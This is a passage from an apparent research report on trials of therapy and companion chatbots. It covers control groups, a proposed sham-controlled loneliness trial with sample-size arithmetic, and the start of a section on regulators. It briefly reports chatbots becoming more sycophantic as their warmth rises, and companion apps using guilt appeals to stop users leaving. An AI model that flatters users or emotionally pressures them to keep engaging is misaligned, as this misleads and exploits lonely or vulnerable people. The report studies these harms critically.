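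*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a third trial, in which researchers in London offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. But the researchers invited 625 patients, randomized 76 and lost touch with 30 of those, so they could have detected only a very large benefit. The low enrollment also suggests that the most realistic control group, patients on an actual waiting list, may be the hardest to recruit.

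### Kai, group therapy or nothing

Kai is a chatbot that people message through WhatsApp or iMessage. It mixes open conversation with exercises from CBT and related therapies, checks in daily and remembers earlier conversations. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weekly sessions of human-led group therapy, or a waitlist (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*).

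Kai reduced anxiety on the GAD-7 by 2.17 points more than group therapy did and by 2.15 points more than the waitlist did, so group therapy apparently did no better than waiting.

The team's second report, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), gives each group's average scores. It covers 977 students under the same trial registration, presumably most of the same people.

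| Average score | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7), week 12 | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), week 12 | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |

More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety came from rising anxiety in the other two groups. Shoshani told Dolan (2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*) that the trial coincided with a prolonged period of national stress in Israel. That could explain why anxiety rose, but not why it rose only among students without Kai. Discouragement from being told to wait is also a poor explanation, because anxiety rose just as much among students in therapy.

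Drug researchers sometimes check a trial's assay sensitivity by testing an established drug alongside the new drug and the placebo. If the established drug fails to beat the placebo, a tie between the new drug and the placebo is weak evidence that the new drug doesn't work. Group therapy could have served as the same kind of check in the Kai trial, but it did not beat the control on anxiety.

This failure doesn't cancel Kai's lead over the waitlist, since the trial could detect a difference in anxiety scores. With more than 320 students per group, it was also large enough to detect a useful benefit from group therapy. The most natural interpretation is that this group therapy did nothing for these students' anxiety. If so, Kai beat a second control that didn't work, which provides no evidence that it can outperform effective human treatment.

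The therapy may have been weak, because each psychologist led about 20 students at once, which leaves little time for each student's worries. Students attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average, so low attendance wasn't the problem.

Depression is a fairer outcome for comparing Kai with human help, because group therapy did beat the waitlist on it, by 1.25 points. Kai did 0.65 points better than group therapy (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.30), but the difference was not significant at the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they tested several outcomes. So Kai did about as well as group therapy, or slightly better, on an outcome where group therapy worked.

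Expectation could have produced some of Kai's lead. All outcomes were self-reported, and participants knew which group they were in. Kai also sent its users weekly summaries of how their symptoms were changing, and someone who has just read that their anxiety is improving may report less anxiety on the next questionnaire. Kai's perceived warmth is less likely to explain its advantage over group therapy, because students rated Kai about as warm and professional as the human therapists, according to Dolan.

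HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that 57.9% of Kai users who started with clinical levels of anxiety no longer had them after 12 weeks, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. This comparison deserves some caution because the waitlist figure is surprisingly low. Regression to the mean alone would normally bring more than one in ten people back below a cutoff in three months. Rising stress during an unusual spring in Israel may have kept people on the waitlist above it, in which case the contrast with Kai reflects those conditions as much as the app.

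Students who sent Kai more messages improved more, and lonelier students wrote about twice as much as the least lonely ones. Shoshani and colleagues treat engagement as the likely way Kai helped. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Neither team randomly assigned people to heavy or light use, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Some students may have messaged Kai less because it wasn't helping them.

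Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, but an assistant with no ties to it handled the randomization. ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the trial's public registration, is dated May 12, about a month after data collection began. No student could have finished the 12 weeks by then, so the researchers listed their outcomes before seeing the results. The registration lists substance use as a sixth primary outcome, while the published trial names only five. It also describes a second experiment that compares Kai with individual sessions at the university's counseling service, which should be harder to beat than a group of 20.

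### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Even a flawless comparison with human therapy would not show whether an app needs its therapy content to work. Kuta and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving one control group a different chatbot. Their app, ChatMind, follows solution-focused brief therapy, which helps clients define a goal and find a small step toward it. For three weeks, 44 people were assigned three ChatMind sessions a week. Another 60 had three conversations a week with ordinary ChatGPT, which the researchers told them to treat as an AI therapist. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

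PHQ-9 depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than in the questionnaire group. The two chatbots differed by 0.03 standard deviations. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale.

One interpretation is that the therapy content adds little, because people who described their troubles to ChatGPT, a general assistant, did as well as people whom ChatMind, a purpose-built app, led through a structured method. The ChatGPT group was also more likely to complete all nine conversations (62%, compared with 39% for ChatMind). If this interpretation holds up, a company selling a therapy chatbot would have to justify its price by something other than better results, such as safer handling of a crisis.

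Another reading is that the trial was far too small to tell whether ChatMind and ChatGPT differ in their effect on depression. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.46 standard deviations in ChatMind's favor to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. That range is at least twice as wide as acupuncture's disputed advantage over sham. The researchers planned the trial to detect only a huge difference, of 1.24 standard deviations, and described it as a pilot. About four in ten people in each group did not complete the final questionnaire.

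The second reading is the safer one, because these data can't show that the chatbots are equivalent.

A larger trial might still not isolate the effect of the therapy content, because ChatGPT also provides plenty of it. When a user describes a problem at work, ChatGPT may well ask about their goals and suggest a first step, which is what solution-focused therapy consists of. The comparison therefore tests what ChatMind's instructions and structure add to a model that can already do this. A company could use the result to judge whether its product improves on the free alternative, but a psychologist would learn less about whether the method works.

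Comparison with the trial's third group, which completed questionnaires, also can't rule out expectation effects. Participants were generally open to AI-based therapy, and their only reward was access to ChatMind. The questionnaire group had to wait three weeks for that access, so it was in practice a waitlist. The researchers also told this group not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the wait, so some may have given up support they already had.

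### The same exercises on paper

Kuta and colleagues kept the conversation and varied the therapy. Limbic, a British company, did the reverse in a six-week trial of Limbic Care, its generative chatbot app for CBT. It recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores who weren't in therapy. Some got the app and the others got a PDF workbook with the same lessons and exercises.

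People used the chatbot for an average of 61 minutes over the six weeks, compared with 16 minutes for the workbook, but they did not improve faster. PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 2.97 points with the chatbot and 2.81 with the workbook. GAD-7 scores fell by 2.70 points with the chatbot and 3.46 with the workbook, although the workbook group started out more anxious and so had more room to improve.

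This tie is more informative than the one between ChatMind and ChatGPT. Based on calculations from the published averages, the app's advantage in depression was probably at most about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also preferred apps to workbooks from the start, so their expectations should have favored the chatbot.

The company pointed out that the 30% of app users who completed at least one "guided session", in which the chatbot explores a problem and recommends exercises for it, tended to improve more. But those users chose to complete an 11-minute session without being paid for it, so they may have been more motivated or less unwell than the others. When the researchers compared them with people who had read a reasonable amount of the workbook, the app users did better in daily functioning but not in anxiety or depression.

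The workbook contained the CBT, so it was not a sham. The trial tested what a conversation adds to the exercises and found more use but no measurable extra relief. It can't show whether the exercises themselves helped, because no group went without treatment. Participants had to score above a cutoff to take part, so regression to the mean, along with natural recovery, could account for much of the improvement in both groups.

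Limbic's 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* blinded the clinicians who rated transcripts of therapy conversations, but not the people receiving therapy. Blinding the raters is a sensible way to judge a chatbot's technique, because it keeps clinicians' opinions of AI from affecting their scores.

Blinding the clinicians who rate transcripts doesn't replace a sham. A user's hopes can affect how they feel regardless of what a clinician later knows about the transcript. Those hopes can also affect the transcript itself, since someone who trusts a chatbot may confide more and give it more opportunities to respond well. Limbic's clinicians scored the therapy, whereas the blinded raters in the Rejoyn trial telephoned patients and scored their symptoms.

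High marks for technique don't guarantee that patients recover. In the Kai trial, the psychologists delivered more than 90% of the planned group therapy, and 91% of the students called the sessions helpful, yet the students' anxiety went up. An expert watching the German back pain trials could have confirmed that the real acupuncturists were using the correct points, but using those points made almost no difference to the patients. Researchers can use ratings of competence to detect bad advice from a chatbot, but to find out whether good advice helps, they have to measure its effect on the people who receive it.

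### Sorting the trials by control

Several of these trials used the PHQ-9, so their results fit on one scale.

| App | Control | App's advantage (PHQ-9 points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 3.50 | Yes |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 2.67 | Yes |
| Kai | Waitlist | 1.91 | Yes |
| AI-delivered CBT (*Anna vs. Judith*) | Waitlist | 1.66 | No |
| AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy (*Anna vs. Judith*) | Waitlist | 0.09 | No |
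| Kai | Group therapy | 0.65 | Borderline |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 0.19 | No |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 0.16 | No |

The apps' advantage over the control group is generally smaller when the control group gets something to do. This is partly because the trials had different participants. Therabot's users were more depressed than Kai's and had more room to improve. But the Kai and ChatMind trials each included one control group that got something to do and one that didn't, and the pattern holds there too.

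The small numbers at the bottom of the table don't measure the apps' specific effects, because the controls were group therapy, ChatGPT and a CBT workbook. All three are meant to help, or at least can, so an app that ties with them may be effective. Rejoyn, by comparison, beat its sham by 1.58 points on the same questionnaire. None of the trials in the table used a control that its designers intended to be inert.

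Meta-analyses found the same pattern before generative chatbots existed. Firth and colleagues (2017) pooled 18 trials of smartphone apps for depression and reported an effect of g = 0.56 against inactive controls and 0.22 against active ones. There is still no equivalent figure for generative chatbots. Shao and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of chatbots for university students included only two comparisons with conversational controls, both between MYLO and ELIZA.

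Other recent meta-analyses report a single average across very different controls. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review of such analyses, describes one that combined 18 trials. Their control groups included people who were on waitlists, read self-help books, rated their mood each day or received virtual reality therapy. The average effect on depression was 0.26, but it doesn't correspond to any choice that a patient or an insurer faces.

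*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports that, across 11 trials with 2,220 participants, chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. This average predicts little about a new, similar trial, whose true effect would probably fall between a benefit of 1.50 standard deviations and a harm of 0.58 (the prediction interval).

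The averages also differ for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a benefit of 0.40 for depression across ten trials but almost none for anxiety (0.03) across eight. The anxiety trials had similar results, and the confidence interval excludes any benefit larger than about 0.15. Therabot's effect on anxiety was more than five times that limit. Generative chatbots may relieve anxiety better than the apps in those eight trials, or Therabot's users may have started with more anxiety and so had more room to improve. Weaker controls could also explain part of the difference.

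Druart and colleagues are planning a review that should make such comparisons easier. They will collect studies of patient-facing chatbots built on large language models, published since January 2023, and record which control each used and why. For each study, two reviewers will judge separately whether the control accounts for the placebo response and for the placebo effect, a distinction that matters for waitlist controls. They will also check whether studies with weaker controls report positive results more often. They had not begun screening studies when they submitted their protocol, which was published in 2026. The review could show how rare well-matched controls are, but not how much of the benefit remains when researchers use them, because Druart and colleagues plan to record only whether each result was positive.

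## How to design a sham-controlled trial of a companion chatbot

Suppose a company claims that its companion chatbot reduces loneliness over 12 weeks. This section proposes a trial design to test that claim, based on evidence from earlier trials. Nobody has run this design, and its cutoffs and targets are suggestions.

### Naming the ingredient

The claim is about the whole product, but a sham has to leave out a specific ingredient. Companions combine a friendly tone, a memory of earlier conversations and replies to what users say about their own lives. This trial tests the last of these, personal conversation, because it is the most obvious reason a companion might make someone less lonely. A company that credits memory instead would need a different sham, so companies should name the ingredient they are testing in the trial's public registration before recruiting anyone.

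The sham should match the companion in every respect except the active component. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) describes this ideal much as the FDA does, with the same design, components and length of treatment. No believable conversation will fully meet that standard, so researchers have to decide which shortcoming to accept.

### Four candidate shams

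| Sham | What it removes | What it leaves in | How users might detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without memory | Recall of earlier conversations | Warmth, sympathy, personal talk | Mentioning something they said last week |
| Same warmth without personal topics | Talk about the user's own life | Friendliness, humor, memory for subjects discussed | Raising a problem and getting a change of subject |
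| Same interface with neutral conversation | Personal talk and warmth | Fluent, useful replies | Noticing the flat tone |
| Scripted replies | Any response to what the user wrote | Screens, reminders, daily routine | Writing almost anything unexpected |

Memory is the easiest feature to remove without changing the others. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a second AI model summarized each conversation, and the researchers added the summaries to the chatbot's instructions. To create a version without memory, they left the summaries out. But users notice when a chatbot forgets, so they may guess which version they have. The version without memory also still gives sympathetic replies, so this sham suits a company that wants to know whether memory is worth building.

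Neutral conversation removes both warmth and the chance to confide, so a trial couldn't show which one users had missed. Changing warmth also changes sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. When Kirk and colleagues raised their chatbot's warmth from the lowest setting they tested to the highest, its rate of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. A cold sham would therefore contradict users more often, and it might also put them off. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version in the trial, 15.8% felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

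Scripted replies come closest to being inert, but users would soon notice the script. A designer could hide it by having the chatbot ask all the questions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* describes a control app that similarly replaced the coach with questions about users' traits and preferences. Even a very bare app may not be inert. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022) describes a schizophrenia trial whose control app displayed only a countdown to the end of the study. Its users improved on some secondary outcomes and did not do significantly worse than users of the real app. Lutz and colleagues suggest that opening an app regularly may give people helpful structure, although natural improvement could produce the same result.

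The sham that best isolates the active ingredient is a warm chatbot that avoids personal topics. It would have the companion's name, appearance and sense of humor, but would talk about films, food, history or the news. If a user mentioned a bad day, it would reply with one kind sentence and return to the subject. It would remember details such as which films the user hated, so that it didn't seem forgetful. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a commentary on the MIT and OpenAI trial, also favors impersonal conversation as a placebo.

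People seem willing to spend time on impersonal conversations with a chatbot. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants assigned impersonal topics averaged 4.92 minutes a day, and those assigned personal topics averaged 5.12. Those who could talk about anything averaged 6.02, so people may still spend a little longer with a companion that allows every subject than with the sham.

Written instructions alone will not keep the sham impersonal. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation. Chatbots following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of friendliness. A lonely user who keeps bringing up their divorce could probably make the sham more personal in the same way. A second program should check each reply before the user sees it, and the researchers should report how much of the sham's conversation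 became personal anyway.

The main weakness of this sham is that a friendly chat about films is still company. If warmth relieves loneliness, the sham will relieve it too, and the comparison will measure only what confiding adds. The trial needs two more groups to test whether either chatbot helps.

### The four groups

The trial would recruit adults who score at least 45 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* reviewed 25 trials, only three of which required a minimum level of loneliness. People who aren't lonely have little room to improve, so admitting them would make a useful companion look less effective. A cutoff causes regression to the mean, but to the same extent in every group.

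| Group | Does something reply? | Is it about the participant's own life? |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Yes | Yes |
| Sham | Yes | No |
| Journaling | No | Yes |
| No assigned app | No | No |

The researchers would suggest that the first three groups use their apps for ten minutes on most days. The journaling group would write about their day in an app with the same reminders as the chatbots. Comparing this group with the chatbot groups would separate the effect of writing about one's life from the effect of getting an answer, though not perfectly, because people may expect less from a journal than from an AI.

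The last group would carry on as usual. Researchers would not promise them the companion later, because that would give them a reason to postpone seeing friends or joining a club. All four groups would receive the same payments for completing questionnaires, and nobody would be paid for using an app, since paid use is poor evidence of whether a product can hold people's interest.

To keep the staff blinded, the trial could borrow a method from *Cognitive–behavioural therapy smartphone app for low mood and worry management* (Janbakhsh, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a small trial of an AI-supported app for female veterans. All participants download the same app and enter a personal code that opens either the real version or the sham. The researchers don't know which codes open which version.

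### What the consent form says

The Rejoyn researchers told participants that either app might be effective. Lutz and colleagues point out that such wording can change how much people improve for reasons unrelated to the ingredient being tested, and therefore how many participants a trial needs.

This trial would instead tell people about the sham, as drug trials tell people about the placebo. The form could read: "You may receive one of two chatbots, a writing task, or no task. One chatbot lacks a feature that may help with loneliness. When the study ends, we will tell you which chatbot you had." The researchers would conceal only which feature was missing and which chatbot each person had. They would not claim that both chatbots should help, or let anyone think that a human was replying.

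The consent form should have a separate paragraph on privacy. Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their trial to ask for participants' conversations, because people who expect an audience may write differently. In a trial with lonely people, however, software has to screen messages for signs of danger while the trial is running. The form should explain this screening and state that staff will read a conversation during the trial only if the software flags it. Researchers can ask for the rest of the transcripts afterward.

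### Testing the sham before the trial

A four-week pilot would randomly assign 300 people who already use AI for company to the companion, the warm sham or a scripted quiz. All three groups would read the same consent form. Experienced users are the right testers because they know what a companion normally does.

The pilot would first check whether the sham is credible. Janbakhsh and colleagues plan to proceed to a larger trial only if no more than 20% of sham users identify their app as the sham. With about 30 people in that group, a result of exactly 20% would mean the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Their criterion also doesn't measure what users of the real app believe. It would be better to require that the share of people who think they have the full version differ by no more than 15 percentage points between the companion and sham groups. After the first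 conversation, the two groups should also expect similar relief from loneliness, and they should use their chatbots on a similar number of days.

It is harder to check that the sham is inert, because a convincing sham should make some people feel better just by giving them hope. If the warm sham and the scripted quiz raise equal hopes but sham users become less lonely than quiz users, friendly conversation probably has an effect of its own. With 100 people per group, however, the pilot could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could show that a sham was a strong treatment but not that it was inert. The comparison would be even less informative if quiz users lost faith in their app after a few days.

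### Tracking hopes, guesses and other chatbots

Before assignment, participants would rate how much they expected each of the four options to reduce their loneliness, and they would rate their own option again after the first session. At the end of the first week, before much benefit could have built up, both chatbot groups would guess which version they had and explain why. They would guess again at week 12, after the last loneliness questionnaire. The researchers would then use a blinding index to compare the two groups' guesses. Varying what people are told as well as what they get would better separate the effect of expectation from the effect of the ingredient, but it would require several more groups.

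Participants can open ChatGPT or another companion at any time. Researchers should record this use rather than ban it, because a ban would make the no-app group a test of giving up AI. A browser extension like the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could log visits to AI services without blocking them or storing what people wrote. It would miss many phone apps, so participants would also answer a weekly question about their AI use and could share their phones' screen-time records.

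When people in the control group use chatbots outside the trial, the measured difference between groups shrinks. Suppose the companion lowers loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations, but 30% of the no-app group find a similar chatbot and benefit equally. That group then improves by 0.15 on average, and the measured effect falls to 0.35. Detecting this smaller effect takes about twice as many people.

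### How many people the trial needs

A simple rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

People per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

It assumes 80% power, which means the trial would detect a true effect of size d four times out of five. It also assumes the usual 5% two-sided threshold for statistical significance.

The 16 comes from the standard error, which measures how far a result typically differs from the true value by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error of d is about √(2/n). For a trial to have 80% power at the 5% threshold, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7 ÷ d², which researchers round to 16 ÷ d².

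| True effect (d) | People per group | Both groups | Recruits if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 356 | 445 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 4,000 |

An effect of 0.5 is an optimistic but reasonable guess when the companion is compared with no assigned app. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 280 studies, found a small to moderate short-term effect, which *The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness* reports as 0.50. An effect of 0.2 is more realistic when the companion is compared with a sham. *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* pooled two trials that compared mindfulness apps with active or sham apps, and found an advantage of 0.27 for the mindfulness apps on depression, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.53.

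A two-group trial costs more with a sham than with no app as the control, because the sham group improves too and the difference between groups shrinks. If the effect is 0.5 against no app but 0.2 against a sham, the sham trial needs 6.25 times as many people, since the required sample size grows with the square of the ratio between the two effects. At $300 per recruit, the trial against no app would cost $48,000 and the trial against a sham $300,000, excluding the cost of building the sham.

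The proposed trial would recruit 1,500 people: 500 for the companion, 500 for the sham, 250 for journaling and 250 for no app. If 20% dropped out, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 between the chatbots and about 0.24 between either chatbot and either smaller group. Researchers would first test the companion against no app, and would test it against the sham only if it did better than no app. Fixing this order in advance stops researchers from running several tests and reporting whichever one succeeds.

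Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start can reduce the number of participants needed, because loneliness is fairly stable. If scores at the start and at week 12 have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed falls by 36%, from 400 per group to 256. The trial should still recruit 400 per group, because the effect of personal conversation may be smaller than 0.2, and because a larger trial would give more convincing evidence if the groups did equally well.

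### When a tie counts as evidence

Before the trial, researchers set an equivalence margin, the largest difference between the products that they would consider too small to matter. They declare the products equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This helps them distinguish real equivalence from a trial that was too small to detect a difference.

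For this trial, the equivalence margin could be 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. If the standard deviation is 10, that is 2 points on the UCLA scale, or a one-step change on each of two answers. A company shouldn't choose the margin alone, since a wide margin makes it easy to call a weak product equivalent to a good one. Lonely people could help by judging how large a difference they would notice.

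In Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold chatbots, the conclusion depends on the equivalence margin. The confidence interval for social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so the chatbots were equivalent with a margin of 0.2, but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of 0.05. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika and word games couldn't have established equivalence at either margin. It had only 183 participants, so even a measured difference of zero would have left an interval from about −0.3 to 0.3.

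With 400 people finishing in each chatbot group, an unadjusted interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the measured difference. If the companion and sham were truly equal, the trial would have a 61% chance of showing it. Adjusting for starting loneliness raises that chance to about 88%, assuming the same correlation of 0.6.

### Outcomes beyond the loneliness score

The main outcome would be the UCLA Loneliness Scale score at week 12. Participants should complete the scale at a set time in the morning, away from the app, because a pleasant chat can lower loneliness for an hour without having a lasting effect.

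Time with other people is a useful second outcome. Zhao and colleagues sent short daily surveys asking how many people participants had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing. These are still self-reports, but it's easier for participants to count yesterday's conversations than to rate their loneliness over a month. A trial could also ask each participant to nominate a friend or relative, who would report how often the two had been in touch without knowing the participant's group.

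After week 12, both chatbot groups could keep their chatbots for another 12 weeks, without reminders or suggested minutes. Continued use would show whether people want the product when researchers aren't asking them to use it. This measure is ambiguous, though, since people may return because the companion helps or because they can't stop using it. De Freitas reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

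Researchers can ask separately how much people like the chatbot and how much they would miss it, to tell the two apart. Kirk and colleagues found that over a month, 23% of their participants came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder when each week's conversations ended. They estimated that a warm chatbot discussing emotional topics would produce one extra case for every 11 people, compared with a cold one discussing politics. They counted any rise or fall in the ratings, however small, so many of these cases may be mild.

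Fang and colleagues also used questionnaires on emotional dependence and on problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. After the first week, their participants averaged 1.45 out of 5 for dependence, close to the minimum. A few people can have serious problems even when the average is that low, so the trial should report how many people cross a threshold set in advance.

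Some commercial companions also try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals, and these tactics increased engagement. Investigators should switch these tactics off in both chatbots. The company could then cite the result only for a version of its app without them.

### Dropout and model changes

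Dropout can make a companion chatbot look more effective than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 users improve by 5 points, while the other 20 don't improve and drop out. The true average improvement is 4 points, but the average among those who remain is 5. The extra point is half of the 2-point advantage the trial is designed to detect.

Researchers should keep collecting questionnaires from people who stop using the app, and analyze all participants in the groups they were assigned to. This is realistic over a few months. Kirk and colleagues kept about 90% of their participants for four weeks, with no sign that dropout differed between versions. Longer studies lose more people. In *Living with AI Companions*, 37% of Character.AI users answered the follow-up survey a year later. A quarter of those who answered had stopped using chatbots altogether, and a trial that surveyed only current users would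 have missed them.

The chatbot must also stay the same throughout the trial. Gallegos and colleagues made no changes to their sham app once their study began, but a company that rents its language model from another firm may not be able to prevent changes. The safest option is to run both chatbots on a saved copy of an openly available model, with fixed instructions, memory software and safety filters. Kirk and colleagues used an open model in their experiments, though they acknowledge it was much smaller than the leading systems. A company that sells a companion built on a stronger model would need its supplier to guarantee a fixed version for the whole trial, probably for a year or more including recruitment and follow-up.

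Some changes will be unavoidable, such as repairing a failed safety filter. Researchers should make any such change to both chatbots on the same day and record it. The comparison would remain fair, but the result would be an average across two versions of the product. A drawback of freezing the model is that the company may have replaced it by the time the results appear.

### Protecting participants

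Every group needs the same crisis support, including the group with no app. All participants would get emergency contacts and a weekly question about suicidal thoughts, and a clinician would call anyone whose answer caused concern. The companion, the sham and the journal would use the same software to detect messages that suggest danger. When the software detected one, the sham would drop its restriction on personal topics and direct the user to help.

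Janbakhsh and colleagues put an "SOS" button with emergency contacts in both their real app and their sham. The real app's chatbot also directs users to the button if their writing suggests danger. The protocol doesn't describe any such detection in the sham, although the sham invites people to write about their dreams. In a companion trial, leaving detection out of the sham would be unsafe and would add another difference between the groups.

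Their rules for recording harm are a good starting point. They flag anyone who reports suicidal thoughts on more than half of days, or whose depression worsens from mild or moderate to severe, and an independent committee receives weekly updates. But they check only at weeks 6 and 10, which is too seldom for people who talk to a chatbot every day. They also exclude people who start with severe depression. A first companion trial could reasonably do the same, though it would provide little evidence about some of the users most at risk.

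Ending the trial may also hurt participants. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers then told them that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. 44% took it, even though they could have finished at once for the same pay. These participants were ordinary adults after a month, and lonely people may take the loss harder after six months.

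Participants should know the closing date from the start and get reminders as it approaches. They should be able to save their conversations and say goodbye, and staff should check on them two weeks after the closing date. Participants should also be able to leave early at any time. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, though people pressed it only for technical problems.

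After the week-24 questionnaire, the researchers would tell all participants which version they had used, what the sham lacked and why they had concealed it. Anyone who objected could withdraw their data. Sham users may feel foolish for enjoying the sham, so staff should explain that it was designed to be friendly. Janbakhsh and colleagues will offer their sham group the real app afterward. A companion trial should wait for its results before offering the companion, because it may make people lonelier.

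### People who already have a companion

A withdrawal design starts with existing users and randomly assigns some of them to stop. A trial of new users can't show what a companion does for someone who has relied on one for two years. Zhao and colleagues note that the number of people who don't use AI is shrinking, so such a trial may also become hard to run.

A trial of a companion chatbot could ask half of a group of regular users to stop using it for four weeks and the other half to stop for one day. Secretly replacing their companion with a sham would be cruel, and users would notice the change in the first conversation. Participants can't be blinded to a pause either, so this design measures the effect of the whole product, including any hope users attach to it.

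Not everyone will comply. Among people who finished Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 81% of the two-week group avoided AI throughout, compared with 92% of the one-day group. Companion users would probably find it harder. The trial would have to be large. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.3 but found one of about 0.10, and detecting an effect that small takes 1,600 people per group by the simple rule. Taking several measurements from each person reduces that number. Researchers should also balance the groups by how long people have had their companion. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, while hours of daily use made no difference.

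A rise in loneliness during the pause could mean that the companion had been keeping loneliness down, or that losing the companion caused temporary distress, much as quitting coffee can cause headaches. Weekly measurements would help distinguish the two, because distress from the loss should fade, while loneliness that the companion had been relieving should persist. Four weeks may be too short to see the difference. Participants must be free to resume using the companion at any time, and researchers shouldn't recruit anyone who depends on one to cope with suicidal thoughts.

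### Reading four possible results

These invented figures show the average fall in UCLA scores at week 12.

| Result | Companion | Sham | Journaling | No app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion beats everything | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Both chatbots beat the rest | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Every activity beats no app | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing beats no app | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the companion beat every control, that would suggest that confiding in something that replies helps more than friendly chat or private writing. Before drawing that conclusion, the researchers should check participants' guesses about which version they had. If most sham users had recognized theirs as the sham in the first week, their disappointment could explain the 3-point gap.

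If both chatbots beat the journal, and the interval for the difference between them lay inside the equivalence margin, the company could say that lonely people do better with its product than without it. It couldn't credit personal conversation for the benefit, which might come from friendly talk on any subject or from people expecting more from an AI than from a notebook. A follow-up trial could test the effect of expectations by giving everyone the same chatbot and varying how researchers describe it.

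If journaling worked as well as the chatbots, the most likely causes of any improvement would be things all three groups shared, such as a daily routine, the feeling of doing something about loneliness, or a wish to please the researchers. A lonely person could then save money by keeping a journal instead. The companion might still be the better choice if its users were still less lonely at week 24 and most of the journal writers had stopped writing.

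If no group did better than the no-app group, and the confidence intervals were narrow, the companion would have no useful average benefit for people like these over 12 weeks. The researchers would need to rule out heavy chatbot use in the no-app group. They would also lack proof that the trial could detect a real benefit (assay sensitivity), because none of the four groups gets something known to relieve loneliness. A fifth group that exchanged messages with another person could provide that proof, since messaging a person relieved loneliness among the Canadian students in Li and colleagues' trial. If companion users ended up lonelier than people with no app, as people assigned to daily AI conversations did in France, the sham group would help show whether the harm came from confiding in a chatbot or from talking to one at all.

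## What evidence regulators ask for and what they should require

If a chatbot did better than usual care in a trial but no better than its sham, one authority could reasonably approve it and another reject it. Health authorities have already disagreed in this way about acupuncture, using largely the same trials.

### Four decisions on acupuncture

NICE recommended acupuncture for low back pain in 2009, relying mainly on evidence that patients who got it did better than those who got usual care. In 2016 a new NICE committee accepted that acupuncture beat usual care, but also wanted a benefit beyond the effects of context and placebo. The committee found no consistent, worthwhile advantage over sham acupuncture, so NICE told doctors not to offer it.

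In 2021, a third committee looked at chronic primary pain, which is pain that lasts more than three months and that no other condition adequately explains. It found that acupuncture had short-term benefits compared with both sham acupuncture and usual care, and recommended a single course if it took no more than five hours of staff time. English doctors can therefore offer acupuncture for unexplained widespread pain but not for ordinary back pain.

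Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, first proposed to pay for acupuncture only for back pain patients in approved trials. In January 2020 it dropped the trial requirement, citing improvements in pain and function and the need for alternatives to opioids. It did not require a clear advantage over sham acupuncture.

| Decision | Ruling | Comparison that mattered most |
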